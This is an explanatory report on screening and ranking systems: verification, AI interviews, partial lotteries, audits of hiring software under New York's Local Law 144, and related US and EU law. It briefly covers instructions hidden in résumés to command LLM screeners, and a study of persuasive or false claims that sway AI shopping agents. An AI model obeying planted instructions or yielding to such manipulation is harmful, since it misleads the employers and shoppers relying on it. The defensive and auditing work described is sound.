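A selector can make lying unprofitable by checking a random sample of claims. If a candidate gains *G* from an unchecked false claim and loses *P* from a checked one, then on average lying loses more than it gains when the chance of a check is above *G*/(*G* + *P*). With a gain worth $5,000 and a penalty worth $20,000, the selector has to check more than one candidate in five. This works only if the claims can be verified and candidates believe the threat. It can also exclude honest people without documents, such as a refugee whose university has closed or a technician whose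 shipping company went bankrupt.

Work samples and structured interviews measure ability more directly. A work sample asks the candidate to do part of the job. In a structured interview, every candidate answers the same job-related questions and the interviewer scores the answers against a fixed guide. In *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (2022), Sackett, Zhang and co-authors combined decades of research and estimated a correlation with job performance of 0.42 for structured interviews and 0.33 for work samples, compared with 0.19 for unstructured interviews and 0.07 for years of experience.

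These are large improvements on a count of years, but even with a correlation of 0.5, a selector who has places for 5% of the pool will reject 76% of the best 5%. The order of the steps also matters, because if a résumé screen rejects 70 of 100 good applicants, a better interview can select only from the remaining 30.

With automated interviews, employers can test more people before rejecting them. In *Better Together* (2025), Aka, Palikot and co-authors randomly assigned about 37,000 applicants for a junior software job to either an ordinary résumé screen or a structured video interview conducted by AI. Those who passed either stage then had the same final interview with a human, who did not know which route they had taken. Of those from the AI interview, 53% passed, compared with 29% of those from the résumé screen. The AI interview also tended to select people with less experience, which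 suggests it found able candidates the résumé screen would have missed.

In another large experiment, *Voice AI in Firms* (2025), Jabarian and Henkel randomly assigned 70,000 applicants for customer-service jobs to an interview with an AI or a human recruiter. Human recruiters made the hiring decision in both cases. The AI interviews led to 12% more job offers, and 17% more people were still in the job after a month. Since everyone was interviewed, this experiment is better evidence about the quality of the interviews than about the effect of removing a résumé screen.

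Neither experiment shows that interviews remain reliable once applicants learn to game them, and some applicants already read answers from an AI-written script. A supervised test is harder to fake, but it takes more of applicants' time. If 1,000 applicants each spend two hours on a work sample for 50 places, they spend 2,000 hours, and most get nothing in return. People with a full-time job or children to look after are more likely to drop out. Paying applicants for the work, as Galdin suggests, would reduce this loss.

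### Drawing lots among close candidates

In a ranking, even a tiny difference in score can decide which of two candidates is accepted. Suppose score and quality have a correlation of 0.5, as in the earlier example with 10,000 candidates and 500 places. A candidate with a score of 1.7 is better than one with a score of 1.6 only 52% of the time, so a lottery between them would be nearly as accurate.

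In *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (2024), Jain, Creel and Wilson argue that lotteries can also be fairer than strict rankings. People with slightly lower scores often still have some claim to a job, a loan or medical treatment. A strict ranking ignores that claim and treats an uncertain prediction as certain. The paper recommends basing each person's chance of selection on how strong their claim is and how uncertain that judgment is. It also points out that randomizing can keep many selectors with similar models from all rejecting the same person.

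Drawing lots for some of the places can reduce accuracy only slightly. In the example, a selector who takes the 500 highest scorers gets 122 of the 500 best candidates. If the selector instead took the top 250 and drew lots for the other 250 places among the next 750, they would get about 114 of the 500 best, and the average quality of those selected would fall from 1.03 to 0.97 standard deviations above the pool's average.

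The lottery changes which good candidates are rejected. About 72 of the best 500 are just below the old cut and would all have been rejected before, but about 24 of them now get in. Another 48 are just above the cut and would all have been accepted, but 32 of them are now rejected. If ten employers used the same scores and held separate lotteries like this one, a candidate in the middle band who applied to all ten would have a 98% chance of at least one acceptance.

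Drawing lots also reduces the reward for gaming, as in the admissions model by Liu, Garg and Borgs. Under this lottery, one extra point can raise a candidate's chance from zero to one-third, or from one-third to certainty, but not from zero to certainty. Braverman and Garg (2019), cited by Frankel and Kartik, argue in a theoretical paper that random selection can make decisions more accurate when candidates game the rule. But a lottery also gives candidates a reason to enter several times, so the selector has to limit each candidate to one entry.

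Several research funders use partial lotteries. The Swiss National Science Foundation can draw lots among proposals that scores cannot separate, which it identifies as those whose plausible range of ranks includes the funding line. In 2022, the British Academy began drawing lots among small-grant applications that met its quality standard. It has since reported more applicants from ethnic minorities and awards to a wider range of institutions, though publicity about the change may have attracted some of the new applicants.

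The Health Research Council of New Zealand has used a lottery for its Explorer Grants since 2013. In a survey of applicants by Liu, Choy and co-authors (2020), 63% accepted a lottery for those grants, but only 40% favored one for other kinds of grants. Winners were more supportive than losers. This evidence shows that lotteries are workable and that many researchers accept them, but not whether the funded research is better or worse than what a full ranking would have chosen.

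The main objection to a lottery is that chance is unfair to people who are slightly better. A researcher whose proposal was the best of the close ones could reasonably complain after losing a draw, as could the 32 excellent candidates who lose their places in the example. But a strict cut is just as unfair to the 72 below it, and that mistake would be repeated wherever the same score is used. The objection is stronger when the score is accurate, because the band of candidates it cannot separate is then narrow and a wide lottery would ignore real differences. A lottery is also a poor substitute for a better test if one is feasible. Unlike an exploration bonus, it does not favor unfamiliar candidates, and it gives no chance to someone like the ship's technician if her score is far below the band.

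### The methods compared

| Method | Gaming it counters | Effect on false rejections |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | Faking by people who don't know the rule | Some, when good candidates omit facts that would have counted |
| Reading only visible text | Hidden keywords and instructions | Very few, if the system deletes the text and keeps the candidate |
| Separating instructions from candidate text | Commands to a language model | Many in the one résumé test |
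| Filtering persuasive text | Sales talk aimed at an LLM ranker | About 1% of honest listings flagged, often for citing authority |
| Lower weight on easily faked features | Cheap changes to those features | Hurts people whose merits appear mainly there |
| Limits on each rater | Small numbers of fake ratings | Holds back good items with few ratings |
| Agreement across camps | One-sided voting | High for notes that are divisive or have few ratings |
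| Partition method | Marking down rivals | A few, from uneven halves |
| Verification and work samples | False claims and polished applications | Can fall if testing comes before the screen; hurts people without documents or time |
| Partial lottery | Fighting for tiny gains near the cut | Slightly more in total, but no longer always the same people |

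## How ranking and screening systems are audited

In an audit, the system's owner or an outsider uses evidence to check whether the system works. Comparing selection rates shows whether one group gets through more often than another. Changing one detail about a candidate shows whether that detail affects the result. For a recommender, an auditor first has to find out what it shows people. To learn how many good candidates a system missed, somebody has to assess the candidates it rejected, which few employers seem to do.

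### Comparing selection rates

New York City's Local Law 144 has applied since July 2023. Employers that give software a decisive role in hiring or promotion must have an independent auditor test it every year, publish a summary and notify candidates. The audit compares sexes and racial groups by their impact ratios:

impact ratio = group's selection rate ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

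If 1,000 men and 600 women apply and the software passes 100 men and 48 women, the selection rates are 10% and 8%, and the women's impact ratio is 0.8. US federal agencies have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, as Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) point out in *Auditing the Audits*. An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.5 can keep using the software, although it may be sued under other laws.

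A screen can get a good ratio even if it is bad at finding able people. If the employer ignored the applications and drew lots to choose 160 of the 1,600 applicants for interviews, men and women would have the same chance, and the ratio would usually be close to 1. If 160 of the applicants were able, the draw would reject about 144 of them.

Software can also select two groups at the same rate but reject a larger share of the good candidates in one of them. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, 100 of each are good, and the software passes 100 of each. If 60 of the men it passes are good but only 10 of the women are, the impact ratio is 1, but the software has rejected 40% of the good men and 90% of the good women.

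For software that gives scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median, regardless of where the employer sets its cutoff. If two groups' scores follow bell curves with the same median, but one group's scores are spread 20% less widely, half of each group scores above the median and the ratio of the two shares is 1. But a cutoff that passes 5% of the more varied group passes only 2% of the other, a ratio of 0.4.

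Gerchick and colleagues collected every audit they could find from the law's first 16 months, which came to 116 audits in 44 reports. About 16% of the reports used test data instead of records of real applicants. In at least one case, the auditor had generated applicants' scores with a random-number function, so the audit provided no information about the software. The law also lets employers rely on records pooled from several companies, which may include few or none of their own applicants.

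In 83% of audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown. Suppose the software selects 20 of 200 women and 20 of 200 men, but the records don't give the sex of another 100 applicants. The women's ratio appears to be 1. If those 100 were all women whom the software rejected, the women's selection rate would be 20 out of 300 and their ratio 0.67. Gerchick and colleagues calculated that 70% of the published ratios could be below 0.8 in a worst case of this kind. The figure fell to 28% when they assumed that the unidentified applicants had the same mix of groups as everyone else.

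### Changing one detail at a time

In a paired test, an auditor submits two applications that differ in one detail and compares the results. The economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan used a similar method in 2001 and 2002. They answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with nearly 5,000 invented résumés and assigned the names at random. Résumés with names common among white Americans got about 50% more callbacks than those with names common among Black Americans.

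Suppose an auditor sends out 1,000 pairs of applications in which one applicant has a year's gap in their work history and the other doesn't. Pairs in which both applicants or neither get an interview provide no evidence of a difference. In 60 pairs, only the applicant without the gap gets an interview, and in 30 pairs, only the applicant with the gap does. A split this uneven would rarely happen by chance. The gap reduces the number of interviews by about three per 100 applications.

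Paired tests are easier to run on software than on recruiters, because an auditor with access to the software can score thousands of pairs without taking up recruiters' time. Auditors can also use them to test for gaming, as in the experiments with hidden text in résumés. An employer could run the same test on its own screening system each time the supplier changes the model.

The method can also find some false rejections. An employer could rewrite the ship technician's application in the vocabulary of network engineering without changing any facts. If the new version passes and the old one failed, the screen was responding to her wording. But the method only tests details that the auditor thinks to change, so a screen that gives no credit for work at sea could pass any number of tests on names, employment gaps and hidden text.

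### What a sentence is worth to an AI shopper

Paired tests also work on AI agents that choose products, but counting how often a product wins can hide large differences in how strongly a cue affects the choice. If an agent always picks the product with an endorsement, the auditor can't tell whether the endorsement only breaks a tie or would outweigh a much higher price. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo address this in *A Cue's Hidden Price* (October 2026) by raising the endorsed product's price until the agent no longer favors it.

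They showed each agent two products with the same price, rating and specifications, and added one sentence, such as an expert recommendation, to one description. They then raised that product's price in steps, to as much as 26% above the other's. The sentence's price equivalent is the premium at which the agent chooses the product half the time. If the product is chosen 60% of the time at a premium of 6% and 40% of the time at a premium of 8%, the price equivalent is 7%. Because agents tend to favor the first option, the researchers put the product with the added sentence first in exactly half of the trials.

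The audit covered 113,472 trials and seven models. With GPT-4o, six of the test conditions won at least 95% of choices at equal prices, but their price equivalents ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%. Simply counting wins would have missed this difference in strength. The table shows results for headphones with four of the models.

| Sentence added | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Claude Sonnet | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
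| A popular choice | 0.7% | 2.0% | 0.2% | 0% |
| Best seller, over 10,000 customers | 12.9% | 10.4% | 1.8% | 13.4% |
| Top best seller, over 100,000 customers | 21.4% | 14.0% | 8.0% | 15.1% |
| Recommended by audio experts | 19.8% | 8.4% | 1.6% | 14.0% |
| Only a few left in stock | 1.6% | 1.7% | 0% | 0% |
| *No sentence: how often the agent picks the costlier of two identical products at a 10% premium* | 1% | 35% | 1% | 0% |

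The last row is a check on the others, because an agent that gives little weight to price will seem easy to persuade. Amazon's Nova Micro picked the more expensive of two identical products 44% of the time when it cost 10% more, and kept choosing a best seller at more than double the price. This is better evidence of how the model handles prices than of how persuasive the claim is.

A price equivalent measures influence, which is not always a mistake. An expert recommendation may be true and worth paying for, and GPT-4o responded to relevance. A recommendation from audio experts was worth only 1.9% on a coffee machine, compared with 21.6% for one from suitable experts. But false claims can sway such agents, as the invented clinical evidence for skincare did, so the price equivalent also indicates how much a dishonest seller could gain.

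The exact percentages are less reliable than a reader might expect from the number of trials, because the researchers used only six pairs of products in each of two categories. GPT-4o's price equivalent for the claim of 10,000 customers ranged from 10% for one pair to more than 26% for another. The models tested are also older than those many shoppers now use, and the results of auditing one model don't carry over to the next.

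### Auditing recommenders

Outsiders usually can't see a recommender company's scores, but they can set up test accounts that behave identically except in one respect, as Kaplan and colleagues did on TikTok. Comparing what these accounts are shown gives good evidence of cause and effect. However, a test account has no friends or real tastes, and the platform may recognize and block it.

Some audits use data donated by a platform's users. Volunteers either install a browser extension that records their feeds or request their own records from the platform, as European data-protection law entitles them to do, and then give the data to researchers. The data show what the platform recommended to actual users, but volunteers may not be typical. The records may list what someone watched but not what they scrolled past.

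Both methods are poor at finding candidates that a recommender overlooks. If a service shows a good song to one user in 10,000, an audit with 500 accounts has only about a 5% chance of seeing it. If the song never appears, the auditor can't tell whether the service ranked it low or discarded it during retrieval.

An auditor with access to the platform's own systems could see which songs each stage discarded. The platform could also show a random sample of discarded songs to a small share of users and record how many enjoyed them. Su and colleagues ran a similar experiment, but they did so inside a platform. Outsiders depend on the company for access, and the company may give them incomplete data.

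### Interviewing a sample of the rejected

An employer can measure its false rejections by assessing some of the people it turned away. Suppose 10,000 people apply and the software rejects 9,500. The employer picks 190 of the rejected applicants at random, interviews them and finds that 19 are good. That is 10%, so the best estimate is that the software rejected 950 good applicants. The 95% range is

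9,500 × (0.10 ± 1.96 × √(0.10 × 0.90/190))

or roughly 540 to 1,360. To halve the width of this range, the employer would need about four times as many interviews.

If 200 of the 500 people who passed are good, the estimate implies that the pool contained about 1,150 good applicants and that the software rejected 83% of them. Only 300 of those rejections were avoidable, because there were 500 places and weaker applicants took 300 of them. Without the sample, the employer could have counted those 300 places but would not have known whether the rejected group included enough good people to fill them. Even the low end of the range, 540, is more than enough. The software still has some value, since 40% of the people it passed were good, compared with 10% of those it rejected.

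Interviewers make mistakes too, and these matter a great deal when few of the people they interview are good. If they recognize 80% of good applicants but also approve 5% of weak ones, approving 19 out of 190 implies that only about 6.7% of the rejected applicants, or some 630 people, are good. The interviewers should not know which applicants the software rejected, because they may judge them more harshly. Some of the 190 will also decline the interview, perhaps because they have already found work, and they may be among the best.

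A random sample of rejected applicants can be used to estimate how many good candidates were rejected, but it will often miss a small group. If the rejected applicants include 40 ship's technicians, a sample of one in 50 has a 45% chance of including none of them. The employer can instead interview a larger share of people with unusual backgrounds. If it interviews 20 of the 40 technicians, it counts each as two people when estimating the total. This works only for backgrounds that the employer can identify in the records.

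If an interview takes $100 of staff time, the sample costs $19,000, or $1,000 for each good applicant it finds, compared with $250 for the ordinary shortlist. The employer can hire the good applicants it finds, so the money pays for recruitment as well as measurement. If the employer can't add interviews, the sample has to replace the bottom 190 people on the shortlist, who then don't get interviewed. If 30% of those 190 were good, the employer would lose 57 good interviewees and gain 19.

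It would be wrong to interview rejected applicants who had no chance of getting the job, because they would give up their time and get their hopes up only to provide data for the employer. A fair audit has to consider them for the job. In other fields, this kind of sampling can do more harm. A lender would have to make loans it would normally refuse, and a borrower who defaults may end up worse off than without the loan. A court that released defendants at random to check its predictions could endanger other people.

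An employer that can't run such an audit could compare lenient and strict screeners, as described earlier, or use public profiles to follow the careers of a sample of rejected applicants. These profiles are easy to check, but using them raises privacy concerns and leaves out people who never got a chance elsewhere.

### How the New York audits have fared

In late 2023, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers for the audits and notices that Local Law 144 requires. They found 18 audits and 13 notices, according to *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024). The other employers did not necessarily break the law, which covers only software that an employer relies on alone, weighs more heavily than any other criterion or uses to overrule people's conclusions. Each employer decides for itself whether its use fits that description, and two employers can use the same product and have different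 obligations. Of 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance" because outsiders can't tell an exempt employer from one that is ignoring the law.

The audits that employers publish may be the more favorable ones. Of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues found, nine were below 0.8. But auditors interviewed for a related study said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that line, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then did not publish it. In the later and larger collection by Gerchick and colleagues, 53% of audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. That figure is not directly comparable with the first because it counts audits rather than ratios, and a single audit can contain dozens of ratios.

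Employers have a financial reason to keep a bad result private. The penalty for a violation is at most $1,500 a day, or about $550,000 a year, and a published ratio of 0.6 could help someone bring a much larger discrimination case. An employer that measured its false rejections might face the same risk if the good applicants it rejected came mostly from one group.

The city has done little to change this calculation. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public agencies, called enforcement of the law ineffective. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarizes the findings. The city's consumer and worker protection department reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies. Enforcement depended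 on complaints, but 75% of the staff's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department. The department agreed to make most of the recommended changes.

### Preparing for a known test

A company has much the same incentive to game an audit as a candidate has to game a screen. If it knows the test, it may be able to improve its result without improving its system. It could pick the period or job category with the best figures, which Gerchick and colleagues call "discrimination-hacking". It could also pass a few extra people from one group to bring a ratio up to 0.8, or give the auditor a different model from the one it uses on real applicants. Volkswagen did something similar with its diesel cars, which ran cleanly only when their software detected an emissions test.

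Researchers propose that auditors make cheating harder by using prior knowledge, such as a set of applications whose quality they have already established. A company could fake equal selection rates by accepting people at random from each group, but it would then misjudge many applicants whom the auditor knows to be good or bad. These applications also give the auditor a limited measure of false rejections, but only for the kinds of good applicants it thought to include.

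Another defense is to send test applications unannounced. If they arrive through the ordinary website and look like any others, the company can't treat them differently. But they take up recruiters' time and may break the site's terms of use, and in a small applicant pool they could push a real person off the shortlist.

Auditors can also compare what a company tells them with independent data, such as results donated by real applicants or users. Suppose the model shown to the auditor gives a different decision from the real one in 5% of cases. If the auditor checks 60 randomly chosen cases against what those applicants were actually told, the auditor has a 95% chance of finding at least one mismatch. But a language model may give different answers to the same application on different days, so the auditor first has to measure how often this happens when nobody is cheating.

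### What the law requires in December 2026

None of the main US and EU laws on hiring software and recommenders expressly requires anyone to measure false rejections. Only the two EU laws come close to requiring a test for gaming.

The leading American case is *Mobley v. Workday*. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with disabilities, sued the software company Workday in 2023, saying its screening system had rejected him 80 to 100 times. According to ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’*, Judge Rita Lin dismissed his claim of intentional discrimination in 2024 but let the rest continue. In June 2026 she also allowed a claim that the software filters people out using indirect signs of disability or illness, such as gaps in employment. Workday denies the allegations and says its customers make the hiring decisions.

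More than 15,000 people have joined the age discrimination part of the case against Workday, and the plaintiffs have asked to represent much larger groups, possibly millions of applicants. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that Workday opposed that request on November 10 and asked the judge to break up the age group. She will hear both requests on March 9, 2027. No court has yet decided whether the software discriminated against anyone.

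The dispute shows how hard it is to audit a screen from outside. Workday argues there is no evidence that its software scored most of the people who joined the case. It also says that 112 of the employers involved had switched on one of the challenged features, nearly 500 had not, and applicants describe the same rejections and silence from both. That weakens the applicants' accounts as evidence, but it doesn't show that the features had no effect, because most applicants get rejected with or without them. A proper comparison would need selection rates for each group of applicants. The plaintiffs' expert couldn't make one for age because the data obtained for the case contain no ages.

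The plaintiffs rely on disparate impact, so they must show that the software disadvantages a protected group, but not that anyone intended it to. Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire* notes that an executive order by President Trump restricts federal use of this theory, so private lawsuits like this one matter more. An employer or vendor can defend a screen that has a disparate impact by showing that it is job-related, which may require evidence that scores predict performance. But a screen that wrongly rejected 80% of good applicants from every group would have no disparate impact, so the employer or vendor would not need this defense.

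State laws also focus on discrimination. Since January 2026, Illinois has banned discriminatory uses of AI in employment decisions and required employers to tell people when they use it, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026). California's civil-rights regulations, in force since October 2025, apply discrimination law to automated hiring tools and require employers to keep related records for four years. The regulations don't require bias testing, but employers can use evidence of it in their defense.

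The EU's AI Act goes further on paper. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists CV-sorting software for recruitment as high-risk, the category with the strictest rules among the uses the Act permits. Those rules were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them for recruitment systems to December 2, 2027. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out that the new date is fixed, whether or not technical standards are ready. Systems already in use by then will be exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A private employer could therefore keep using an old screening system for years without meeting the new requirements.

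The most relevant of those requirements, described on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, is that high-risk systems must resist attempts by unauthorized third parties to exploit their weaknesses, including through inputs designed to cause a model to make mistakes. Instructions hidden in a résumé could well count, so a provider would have reason to test for them. Using a chatbot to write a tailored letter does not exploit a weakness in this sense, and the Act does not require providers to test for that kind of gaming.

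Article 15 also requires providers to state how accurate a system is and by what measure, but it does not require the measure to include false rejections, so a provider could report accuracy only among the people an employer hired. For systems that keep learning in use, providers must reduce the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs. That seems to cover a screen that retrains on the people hired through it and so keeps rejecting the ship's technicians. Checking for this properly would require outcomes for some rejected applicants, which the article does not mention collecting.

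The 2026 regulation may help with the missing data that weakened the New York audits. It lets more companies, including employers that use high-risk systems, process sensitive information such as ethnicity when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias.

A different EU law, the Digital Services Act, covers recommenders and is already in force. Most online platforms must explain the main factors behind their recommendations. Those with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must also offer recommendations that are not based on profiling, assess the risks their services create, and pay for an independent audit every year. The risk assessment must consider deliberate manipulation of the service, including by fake or automated accounts. This requirement is the closest of any in these laws to a general duty to examine gaming, but it concerns harms such as illegal content and threats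 to elections. Platforms have no clear duty to find out how many good songs or sellers they overlook. Since October 2025, approved researchers have been able to request internal data from the largest platforms to study these risks.
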